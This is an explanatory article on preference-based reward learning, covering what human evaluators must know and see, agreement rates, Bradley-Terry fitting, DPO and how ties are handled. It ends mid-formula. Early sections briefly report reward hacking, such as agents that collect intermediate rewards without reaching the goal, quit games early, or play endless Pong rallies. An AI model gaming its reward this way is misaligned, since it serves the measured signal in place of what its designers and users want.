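# What human evaluators must be able to do in preference-based reward learning, and how much error their rankings may contain

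## How a reward is learned from comparisons

Preference-based reward learning trains a machine on people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better. A human evaluator watches two short clips of a robot moving, or reads two replies from a language model, and picks the better one. A program uses many such choices to work out a numerical score for behaviour, and the machine then trains to score highly. Most people know the method as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to two papers that arrived at the idea independently in 2011, under the name preference-based reinforcement learning. The term RLHF has since come to cover other kinds of feedback too, such as corrections and written comments.

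Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each step, an agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a number, the reward. The agent chooses its actions according to a rule called its policy. For a walking robot, the policy might be a function from joint angles and speeds to motor forces. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the average total reward per run. The reward is the agent's only information about what counts as success.

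For many tasks, it is hard to write down a reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward has to be a function of its sensor readings, and it is not clear which function would identify a scrambled egg. A designer can use a rough substitute, but then the agent maximises the substitute. Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and agents that left a game early to avoid negative rewards. This behaviour is usually called reward hacking. Rewarding only final success leaves fewer loopholes but gives the agent little to learn from, and designers who add intermediate rewards to help it learn tend to reopen the loopholes.

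These systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so having a person watch the agent and assign every reward is possible in principle but impractical. Christiano and colleagues instead had people judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. They then fitted a function, called the reward model, to those judgements and used it to supply the reward for the rest.

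### The training loop

In the 2017 version, the policy and the reward model are neural networks that train at the same time. The agent at first acts more or less at random. A program cuts the record of its behaviour into clips one to two seconds long and shows pairs of them to the evaluator, who says which clip is better, that they are equal, or that she cannot compare them. The program stores her answer and the two clips in a database as a preference label, then adjusts the reward model to fit the labels collected so far as closely as possible. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy, using the reward model's output in place of the environment's reward. The changed policy produces new behaviour, from which the program draws new pairs for the evaluator to compare. These processes run in parallel, so the agent never has to wait for the evaluator.

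Evaluators have limited time, so someone must choose which pairs they compare. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the labels and showed evaluators the pairs on which those models disagreed most. In their tests, this gave worse results on some tasks than choosing pairs at random.

Drawing new pairs during training substantially improved results on some tasks. A reward model trained only on an early policy's behaviour has to extrapolate to the behaviour of a better policy, and the policy will maximise the predicted reward even where the extrapolation is wrong. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*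 (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar effect in summarising online posts. Evaluators preferred the policy trained with fresh labels 71% of the time over a policy whose labels all came from the original model's output. On an easier task, continuing a passage in a given style, fresh labels made no real difference.

### From answers to numbers

The evaluator never gives a number, so the fitting step needs an assumption about how rewards turn into choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let $R_A$ be the total reward that the reward model gives to behaviour A, added up over all the steps of the clip, and $R_B$ the total for B. The probability that the evaluator prefers A is then

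$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}.$$

Suppose A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. Then $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ about 2.72, and 7.39 divided by their sum, 10.11, is 0.73, so the evaluator should pick A about 73 times in 100. Equal rewards give 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of 5 gives more than 0.99. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings estimates the chance that one player beats the other. The model therefore allows for an evaluator who sometimes picks the worse behaviour, often when the two are close in value and rarely when they are far apart.

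Fitting means finding rewards that make the recorded answers probable. For one pair, write $y = 1$ if the evaluator preferred A and $y = 0$ if she preferred B. The cross-entropy loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\big[\,y \log P(A \succ B) + (1-y)\log\big(1 - P(A \succ B)\big)\big],$$

and training lowers the sum of this quantity over all the labels. In the example, a vote for A costs $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31, and a vote for B costs about 1.31. Each label also pulls the two rewards apart or together, with a force equal to the probability that the model had given to the answer that did not come. A vote for A widens the gap with a force of 0.27; a vote for B narrows it with a force of 0.73. If the evaluator saw this pair 100 times and chose A in 73 of them, the pulls would balance at a gap of almost exactly 1. In practice she rarely sees a pair twice, and the network has to pool what it gets from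 similar pairs, but the principle is the same. The size of a gap comes from how regularly the answers go one way. Nobody has to state how much better A is.

The formula depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to both leaves the probability unchanged. If both rewards rise by 100, to 102 and 101, the factor $e^{100}$ cancels from top and bottom and the probability stays at 0.73. Adding a constant to the reward of every step also cancels, provided the two clips are equally long. It doesn't affect the trained policy either if all runs have the same length, since every run gains the same amount. Comparisons therefore can't determine where zero lies, however many are collected, and researchers fix it by convention. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to average zero. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions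 with human feedback*, shifted theirs so that the example answers their evaluators had written by hand scored zero on average. Multiplying the rewards does change the probability. Doubling them to 4 and 2 doubles the gap and raises the probability to 0.88.

A learned reward of 2 therefore does not show whether a behaviour is good, because the behaviour may only be the better of two bad ones.

### Robots, games and language models

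The loop depends very little on the kind of behaviour being compared. Christiano and colleagues used it on simulated robots and Atari games, with hired contractors giving most of the human answers. Ziegler and colleagues applied it to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In their work, a behaviour is a complete text written in response to a prompt, and it gets a single reward at the end instead of one at every step. Because reading the prompt takes time, their evaluators chose the best of four texts at once, and 5,000 such choices were enough for the style tasks.

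Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, in three stages. First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. In the second stage, the contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine, and the team trained the reward model on all of these pairs with the loss above. In the third stage, they used reinforcement learning to train the policy against the reward model. They could repeat the last two stages with fresh answers, although most of their comparisons came from models that had only been through the first stage.

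Language models need one extra term. If the policy drifts far from the texts that evaluators compared, the reward model's scores stop being reliable. The training therefore subtracts a penalty, and the quantity that the policy maximises for a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ becomes

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy writes $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before this stage, and $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues the penalty also kept the text coherent, since they had asked the evaluators to judge style alone.

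There is a shortcut through all this. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result, that the best policy under the penalty has the form

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

with $Z(x)$ as the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

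Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible reply. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both replies in a pair and drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula just as the 100 did above. For a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$ the loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

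Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy directly to the labels, using the policy's own probabilities in place of rewards. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) stresses that it needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning stage. In its basic form, DPO also uses a fixed set of labelled pairs and draws no new ones. It still depends on the evaluator and the Bradley-Terry assumption, and a wrong label distorts the policy directly instead of through a reward model.

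Comparisons are no longer the only way to reward a language model. For mathematics or programming, developers can often check the answer or run a test. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert says developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer, as with two poems about a goldfish. He reports that almost everyone still trains on pairs in those cases, with the preferences reduced to one chosen and one rejected reply.

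### Simulated evaluators

People's answers are slow and expensive to collect. They are also hard to study, because nobody can look up whether the clip a person preferred was really better. Researchers therefore often use a simulated evaluator, a program that answers from a reward the experimenter knows, such as a game's score. In the version that Christiano and colleagues used for comparison, the program always picked the clip that had earned more reward in the underlying task. The agent never saw that reward, but the researchers could use it afterwards to measure the agent's performance.

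Because a program that never errs is a poor stand-in for a person, *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of standard tests for preference-based learning, gives its simulated evaluators human faults, one at a time. One evaluator hesitates between clips of similar value, another occasionally presses the wrong button, and a third gives too much weight to the end of the clip. The experimenter sets how often the fault occurs and can increase its frequency to see how the policy changes, which no experiment with real people allows with the same control.

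Text has no game score, so in text experiments the known reward has to come from another model. Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier trained to tell favourable Amazon reviews from unfavourable ones. With 20,000 to 60,000 of the classifier's answers, the policy did nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a large reward model from the InstructGPT work to label 100,000 pairs, and treated that model's output as correct by definition.

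Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, instead tried to make simulated evaluators realistic. They prompted GPT-4 and other language models to act as 13 different evaluators, at 6 dollars per thousand answers, about a fiftieth of what crowdworkers cost. They also reversed a quarter of the answers at random. Without such variability, training in the simulator went differently from training on human labels, especially in how policies exploited the reward model. To test the simulator, they ranked training methods once with simulated answers and once with human answers. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 when they included only the models they had trained themselves. This is good evidence that a simulated evaluator can show which method works better, but weaker evidence about how people make mistakes, since a simulated evaluator has only the faults that somebody built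 in or that its language model shares with people.

In the basic loop, the policy learns the goal only through the evaluator's answers. What must she be able to do for her answers to convey that goal, and how often can she be wrong before the policy trained on them goes wrong too?

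## Judging a behaviour without being able to perform it

A person can teach a machine a task by demonstrating it, scoring each attempt, or saying which of two attempts was better. These take different abilities, and a person can easily have the third without the other two. Most people who watch figure skating cannot skate and could not say how many points a jump is worth, but they can often tell which of two skaters did better.

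People often cannot demonstrate the behaviour they want from a machine. Christiano and colleagues give the example of robots with many joints and bodies unlike a human's. To demonstrate walking on one of their simulated robots, a person would have to set the force at every joint between 10 and 40 times a second. Kaufmann and colleagues see problems with demonstrations even where people can give them. Demonstrations do not reliably reveal the reward behind them, a machine that learns from them struggles to do better than the demonstrator, and people often do not act the way they would want a machine to act.

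A numerical reward can be a hand-written formula, which preference-based learning tries to avoid, or a score that a person gives to each attempt. Scores need a scale that stays the same across attempts and evaluators. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had experts make aesthetic judgements by scoring and by comparing pairs. When they gave scores from 1 to 5, one expert's average was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% for one expert to 81% for another. Their rankings were modestly closer to the group's consensus when they compared pairs, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.92, against 0.71 to 0.87 for scores. Christiano and colleagues also found that it was much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks.

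*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes Deep TAMER, a system in which a person watches an agent and marks its actions as good or bad. Its developers also had the human trainers do the task, and the trained agent outperformed the trainers. The trainers marked single actions rather than comparing clips, but the result shows that an agent can become better at a task than the person who judges it.

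### The argument from recognition

The case for relying on comparisons alone has three premises:

1. The evaluator knows the goal.
2. Whatever makes one behaviour better than another is visible in what she is shown.
3. She can put the behaviours she sees in order.

If all three hold, her preference labels rank behaviours by how well they serve the goal. The reward model turns the ranking into scores, and reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores highly. The hard part of walking is working out which forces to apply at which joint. Reinforcement learning does all of this by trial and error, so the evaluator doesn't have to do any of it.

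Christiano and colleagues give a precise version of what her answers have to be like. Let $o_t$ be what the agent observes at step $t$ of a clip and $a_t$ the action it takes. A reward function $r$ generates her preferences if

$$A \succ B \quad \text{whenever} \quad \sum_t r(o_t^A, a_t^A) > \sum_t r(o_t^B, a_t^B).$$

The evaluator only has to choose between two clips as if she had added up the reward function $r$ over each and picked the larger total. She doesn't have to know $r$, or even that it exists. Her choices don't have to match this ideal every time, because the Bradley-Terry model allows for some wrong answers.

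An evaluator must be able to see which of two failed attempts is nearer to the desired behaviour, so "recognising the desired behaviour" is a slightly misleading name for this ability. An untrained agent flails about, and an evaluator who could recognise only a finished backflip could not rank its first few hundred clips. In Enduro, an Atari driving game, the ability to judge partial progress was an advantage. The game gives points for passing other cars, which an agent acting at random rarely manages, so a simulated evaluator that follows the score has little basis for preferring one clip to another. Christiano and colleagues report that their human evaluators tended to reward any progress towards passing a car. The agent trained on the evaluators' labels did better than one trained on the game's own score with a comparable learning algorithm.

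Late in training, the clips are all fairly good, and the differences that still matter are small. An evaluator may therefore satisfy the third premise for only part of training. She may be able to order the pairs that come up in the first hour but not those in the fifth.

### Contractors judging robots and games

The original evidence that people without special training can judge a behaviour without being able to perform it comes from experiments that Christiano and colleagues ran in 2017. They hired contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm, and gave them a one- or two-sentence description of each task. The contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair of clips, each one to two seconds long. Each training run took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 labels cost about $36, compared with $25 for computing.

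On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human labels were usually only slightly less effective than answers from a simulated evaluator that never made a mistake. Depending on the task, a human label was worth between half a simulated label and a whole one. Human labels did clearly better on the Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this gave the agent a more useful intermediate aim than the hand-written reward's bonus for staying upright.

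Each of the seven Atari games used 5,500 human labels. On most games, the agent trained on these labels did as well as one trained on 5,500 simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as one trained on 3,300 simulated labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest three reasons for the shortfall: mistakes, disagreement between contractors working on the same run, and contractors labelling in bursts, so that many labels covered similar moments of play. They did not report how often contractors picked the wrong clip, so it is hard to say how much each reason mattered.

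In Qbert, a game where a character hops around a pyramid of blocks and changes their colour, the agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level. With simulated labels, it eventually did nearly as well as an agent trained on the real score. The algorithm could therefore learn the game from comparisons, but not from the ones these people made. Christiano and colleagues think that short clips of Qbert may be confusing and hard to judge. This didn't affect the simulated labels, which were computed from the game's score.

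The data are limited by current standards. Each result with human labels comes from a single training run, while the results with simulated labels average three or five runs. For two of the eight robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, a researcher did the labelling because time was short. Still, the pattern across a dozen or so tasks is hard to attribute to chance, and it supports the argument for these tasks. How far that support extends depends on what the researchers did to make the argument's premises true.

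The instructions told the contractors what the goal was. For a one-legged robot called Hopper, they explained which joint counted as the robot's centre, gave first priority to moving it to the right, and used its height to break near-ties. This is close to a reward function written in English. For Reacher, a robot arm that should touch a red dot, the instructions also explained how to weigh good moments against bad ones. They said that being near the dot for a while and far from it for a while is worse than being at a middling distance throughout. Adding up the distances would not give that ranking, because an arm that is 0 cm away for half the clip and 10 cm away for the other half has the same average distance as one that stays at 5 cm. Penalising the square of the distance would, because the first arm's average penalty is then 50 and the second's is 25.

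The experiments therefore show that lay evaluators can apply a goal that somebody has explained to them, but they are weaker evidence that lay evaluators can come up with a goal themselves. In the paper's best-known result, a robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour, although nobody had written a reward for backflips. The researchers made those comparisons themselves, as they did for a robot that ran on one leg and a car that kept level with the traffic. They had chosen these goals, so they knew exactly what they wanted, and they also knew how the algorithm would use their answers.

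For the Atari games, a written explanation was not enough, because it is often hard to tell from short clips what a game is about. The instructions therefore asked contractors to play each game for five minutes first, which taught them what the things on the screen meant. Five minutes is too short to get good at Qbert, but they didn't need to be good at it to judge the clips.

Christiano and colleagues also changed the robot tasks so that evaluators could see everything that mattered. The standard versions subtract reward for large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Torques aren't visible in a video, so the researchers removed the penalty. If they had kept it, the contractors would have had to distinguish a robot that strained its motors from one that moved efficiently. The two could have looked the same, and collecting more labels would not have helped.

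Clip length also affects how much evaluators can see. With very short clips, people needed a while just to understand the situation, but beyond a certain length, the time they took grew in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers chose the shortest clips for which this proportional relationship held. Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. Contractors were told to judge only what happened in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got there, for instance whether it had more lives left. This keeps their answers consistent with a reward that is summed over the steps shown, but an action gets no credit for consequences that come ten seconds later.

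### A crowd judging a walking figure

Seven years later, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple compared people with simulated evaluators much more carefully in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024). They trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority answer became the label. Each of the ten labelling rounds had 200 pairs, of which 100 went into training, so each policy learned from 1,000 labels. Altogether, 2,033 people from 46 countries gave about 280,000 answers. The simulated evaluator answered without error from a hand-written reward for the task. The researchers used this reward, called the reference reward, to decide whether a label was right or wrong.

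They measured success by normalised return, which is the reference reward a policy earned divided by the reference reward earned by a policy trained directly on it, averaged over training. A value of 1 means that the policy trained from comparisons earned as much as the policy trained on the reference reward. The first stage below is a separate test. Both kinds of evaluator labelled the same clips of a figure that had not yet learned anything about the task, and each policy then trained for 20,000 steps.

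| Stage of training | Labels from | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round only | crowd | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | simulated evaluator | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Steps 0 to 190,000 | crowd | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | simulated evaluator | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Steps 190,000 to 500,000 | crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | simulated evaluator | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The crowd did better than a faultless program when the figure was thrashing about at random. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to the crowd's weaker preferences, because people called many pairs equal where the program always picked a winner. This result gives some support to the idea that people can rank failures. But over the first 190,000 steps as a whole, the crowd and the program did about equally well. After that the crowd's policies fell behind, slightly for running and badly for standing.

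Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people can no longer guide the policy well once its behaviour comes close to the target, as one would expect if small differences are hard to see. Their data fit this only in part. Participants agreed with one another more as training went on, with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 at the level of chance and 1 when everyone agrees, rising from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. The crowd's match with the simulated evaluator dropped in the last two rounds for walking, but rose slightly for standing, where the gap in the results is largest.

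At least two other explanations are possible. The crowd's labels may have been good enough for the behaviours people saw, but the reward model trained on them may have extrapolated badly to better behaviours, a problem that Metcalf and colleagues also mention. The gap opens at step 190,000, when the labelling stops, and the policy trains for another 310,000 steps on a reward model that gets no new labels. Or the crowd may have agreed on a slightly different goal from the one in the formula. The figure that the crowd taught to walk was actually running, with both feet off the ground at once. Because the study scores every policy by the formula, we can't tell from its results whether people judged the behaviour badly or wanted something else.

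The crowd's and the program's labels matched less often than the results would suggest. In the first round, they agreed on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and only 58% for running, yet the policies trained to run performed almost equally well. Part of the mismatch arose because the crowd sometimes gave ties and the program never did. A majority vote of fifty people is much more consistent than one person's judgment, so a single lay evaluator could well have done worse than the crowd did in the table.

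### When the evaluator needs to know the field

The second premise is weaker for text than it seems, because an evaluator can read every word of a reply without knowing whether it is true. She can see that a robot has fallen over, but she can recognise a wrong dose only if she knows the right one.

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer 150 patient questions that doctors had answered on a website. Four physicians graded 56% of the model's answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. Lay participants then rated a selection of the doctors' and model's answers without knowing who had written each one. On average, they rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers. In a separate test, participants guessed the source correctly about half the time, no better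 than chance, and said they understood even the low-accuracy answers better than the doctors' answers (4.56 against 4.32 out of 5).

This is not quite a test of preference labels, because the participants rated answers one at a time. The physicians had also graded only the model's answers, so some of the doctors' answers may have been poor too, and several of the published examples are terse and full of typing errors. Still, the study suggests that when lay readers are asked whether an answer is right, which they often can't judge, they respond to how clear it is, which they can. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) divided the work along this line in a small study of medical answers. Five physicians rated accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while ten lay participants rated how easy the answers were to understand and act on, and how trustworthy they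 were.

In law, *Objection Overruled!* (2024) reports that lay people favoured ChatGPT's advice over advice from British lawyers, although they could tell the two apart. The participants rated how willing they would be to act on the advice, not whether it was legally sound. The model's advice may have been better in some cases, but a reward model trained on such ratings would give higher scores to advice people are willing to act on, whether or not it is sound.

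In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), a doctor with one year of experience reached the same overall verdict as a specialist with 23. They and a third doctor, who had four years of experience, compared pairs of answers to 70 questions about medication that hospital staff had sent to a drug information centre. One answer in each pair came from the centre and the other from ChatGPT 3.5. All three doctors judged the centre's answers to be better overall and found factual errors more often in the chatbot's.

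The test was easy, though. The least experienced doctor gave the centre's answers a median of 5 out of 5 for quality of information and the chatbot's a median of 2. With a gap that wide, an evaluator can miss several errors and still choose correctly.

Choosing is harder when both pieces of work are competent. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on tasks from paid occupations, experts from each occupation compared finished work without knowing who or what had produced it. They spent more than an hour per comparison on average and agreed with each other 71% of the time. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts compare each of 5,651 pairs of research reports and found 71.4% agreement.

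An agreement rate of 71% is lower than it sounds, because two people choosing at random between two options agree half the time. If one piece of work is better and each expert independently picks it with probability $p$, the probability that both are right or both are wrong is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. This equals 0.71 when $p$ is about 0.82, so on these assumptions each expert would be wrong nearly one time in five. If the experts share some mistakes, they could be wrong more often and still agree as much.

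Part of the disagreement comes from the subject rather than from a lack of skill. Among the research reports, kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians scoring the answers of medical AI systems agreed 95% of the time on one set of patient-management cases, but only 67% of the time on a set of landmark diagnostic cases. Even specialists barely agreed when they rated steps in the synthesis of complex molecules in *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products* (2026). Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 at chance and 1 when agreement is complete, was 0.24 for the strategic value of a step and 0.13 for its elegance.

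Agreement on emotional support also varies within a single task. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts agreed well on how far a reply soothed the person (a kappa of 0.80) and much less on how far it endorsed what the person had said (0.40). In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three communication experts judged the same conversations as crowdworkers, using the same criteria. The experts mostly agreed, but the paper warns against treating their answers as the truth.

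Specialists and other evaluators can score answers differently and still rank them in the same order. *When AI speaks like a specialist* had clinicians rate answers about inflammatory bowel disease, some written by ChatGPT and some by humans. Specialists in the disease gave an average score of 4.32 out of 5, and other clinicians gave 3.95. If the specialists scored every answer about 0.4 higher, both groups would rank the answers in the same order and give identical preference labels. Expertise improves the labels only where it changes the order, usually because the specialist notices an error or omission that others miss.

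### Whom developers now employ

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public NVIDIA dataset of preference labels for more than 40,000 pairs of replies. NVIDIA recruited over 6,400 evaluators from 77 countries and regions through the companies Scale AI and Translated. Evaluators needed a relevant degree to judge scientific and technical questions, experience as a software engineer to judge code, and fluency in the language to judge replies in languages other than English. General questions, which made up 46% of the set, had no such requirement. At least three people judged each pair, and each gave a short reason for their choice. They could search the internet to check claims but could not use language models.

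The first public sets of this kind had relied on crowdworkers or volunteers with little quality control. Wang and colleagues also observe that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to label data in 2025, directly or through other companies, although they had the strongest language models. In *GDPval*, OpenAI paid experts for comparisons that took an hour or more each, roughly 900 times as long as the contractors of 2017 took to compare two clips. OpenAI used those comparisons to test models, however, so the paper's grading procedure is not evidence of who labels the company's training data.

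The specialists' contribution is harder to measure. Agreement in the NVIDIA set was very high for code, with a weighted kappa of 0.897, but it was almost the same for general questions, at 0.896. Wang and colleagues calculated both figures after keeping only the three most similar answers for each pair and discarding pairs on which those three still differed widely. No lay evaluators judged the same code for comparison. Reward models trained on the new labels scored about 10 percentage points higher on two standard tests than earlier ones, but the set was also larger and more varied than its predecessor, so the improvement can't be attributed to the specialists alone.

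### What the evaluator must know, see and be able to tell apart

The evaluator doesn't need to be able to perform the task, give a behaviour a numerical score, explain her choice or understand the learning algorithm.

She must know:

- the goal, in enough detail to rank two imperfect attempts. This includes which consideration comes first when two conflict, and how a good stretch weighs against a bad one;
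- what the things she is looking at mean, such as the rules of a game;
- for specialised text, enough about the subject to notice a false statement or a missing one, or else how to check and the time to do it.

She must see:

- everything the goal depends on. If it depends on something invisible, such as the force in a joint, someone has to display it or drop it from the goal;
- enough of the behaviour to understand the situation and the consequences that matter.

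She must be able to tell apart:

- two failures, by which is closer to the goal, since early in training there is nothing else to compare;
- two good attempts, by differences as small as those the policy still has to learn;
- a behaviour that is better from one that only looks better, for example because it is more fluent;
- a pair that is equally good from a pair she is unable to judge.

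## Answering better, equal or worse

In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, an evaluator shown two clips could answer that the first was better, that the second was better, that they were equally good, or that they couldn't be compared. The program stored each of the first three answers as a pair of numbers adding up to 1. If the evaluator couldn't compare the clips, the program left that comparison out of the data.

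| Answer | Preference label |
|---|---|
| A is better | (1, 0) |
| A and B are equally good | (0.5, 0.5) |
| B is better | (0, 1) |
| Cannot compare | none |

The first number is the $y$ in the cross-entropy loss, which a tie sets to 0.5.

### Equal, incomparable or unknown

An evaluator who doesn't pick a winner may have found the two behaviours equally good. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives a likely example from a public Anthropic dataset. A user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. In one reply the assistant asks what kind of running interests the user, and in the other it asks what kind of program they want. Across ten reward models trained on that dataset, the average gap between the two replies' scores was 0.0027.

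A pair of answers about *Oliver Twist* is harder to judge. One lists themes of the novel, while the other drifts into remarks about poverty today. The average gap is again zero, but it varied more across the ten models, with a standard deviation of 0.36 compared with 0.22. The answers may be equally good, or the models' scores may differ on which is better.

Sometimes the goal doesn't determine which clip is better. Clips of a robot usually start from different positions. Suppose the robot starts upright in one clip and takes a clean step, while in the other it starts halfway to the ground and saves itself from falling. If nobody has told the evaluator how to weigh a recovery against a step, she may be unable to rank them. To check whether the clips are equal, she can imagine a slightly longer step in the first one. If they were equal, the first clip should now be better. If she still can't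 choose, the clips are incomparable.

The evaluator may also lack a fact she needs to compare the replies. For example, two replies may recommend different doses of a drug when only one dose is safe. The goal is clear, but she doesn't know which dose is the safe one. If she answers "equal", her label trains the reward model to score the safe dose and the dangerous one alike. "Cannot compare" is the better answer, although it doesn't record whether she needed a clearer goal or more knowledge of the subject.

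Discarding a pair keeps a false label out of the data, but the reward model must then extrapolate from pairs that people found easier to judge. In B-Pref, the simulated evaluator skips a pair when neither clip earns enough reward, and calls a pair equal when the two totals differ by less than a set amount. This skipping is closer to "both are bad" than to "I can't tell", but Lee and colleagues found that letting the evaluator skip pairs or call them equal could help on a hard task.

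### What a tie does to the rewards

Write $d = R_A - R_B$ for the gap between the two rewards. With $y = 0.5$, the loss for one pair is

$$\text{loss} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-d).$$

The loss for an "equal" label is lowest when the two rewards are equal ($d = 0$), where it is $\log 2$, or about 0.693. Training on this label therefore moves the two rewards closer together. When A has the higher reward, the gradient of the loss with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}$. For rewards of 2 and 1, this is 0.73 minus 0.5, or 0.23, which is the average of the gradients from one vote for A and one vote for B. The gradient rises to 0.38 at a gap of 2 and never exceeds 0.5.

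A tie also affects behaviours outside the pair. If evaluators prefer A to C and call A and B equal, B's reward moves towards A's and tends to end up above C's, even though nobody compared B with C. Ties alone can't put one behaviour above another, because a reward model that gives every behaviour the same score fits them perfectly.

Christiano and colleagues got many ties in Atari games where points are rare, because both clips often earned nothing and the simulated evaluator then rated them equal. They report that these ties still gave the reward model significant information as long as they were not too common, and that ties never made up a large majority of the data.

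Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, tested what share of ties is too high. They trained reward models from two small language models, Llama and Gemma, on 32,768 pairs each and varied that share. The figures below show how often each reward model scored the better reply higher on RewardBench, a standard test.

| Share of ties | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 83.2% |
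| 25% | 76.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 75.5% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 77.5% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 44.2% | 49.3% |

Both models failed when trained only on ties, and their average loss settled at 0.6931, the value the formula gives for equal rewards. Accuracy showed no clear trend between 0% and 75% ties, although each tie replaced a pair with a winner. Ties had more effect on the size of the gaps between rewards. The reward models trained without ties were far too confident. When a quarter of the training pairs were ties, the average loss on held-out pairs from the original dataset fell from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma.

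A larger reward model supplied the labels in this experiment, so the ties were pairs it scored nearly equally. A human evaluator would also call some pairs ties because she didn't know the answer, and a high share of those ties could do more damage.

### The just-noticeable difference

The Bradley-Terry model gives probabilities for A and B that add up to 1, which leaves no probability for a tie. Two later models allow ties. The first uses the just-noticeable difference, a concept from the psychology of perception that means the smallest difference a person can reliably detect. For example, someone holding two weights may feel no difference between 100 and 101 grams.

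Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, retrace how the statisticians Rao and Kupper built such a threshold into the Bradley-Terry model in 1967. The evaluator perceives the true gap $d$ plus some random error. She answers "A" if the perceived gap is above a threshold $\alpha$, "B" if it is below $-\alpha$, and "equal" if it lies in between. With $\theta = e^{\alpha}$, this gives

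$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + \theta e^{R_B}} = \sigma(d - \alpha), \qquad P(B \succ A) = \sigma(-d-\alpha),$$

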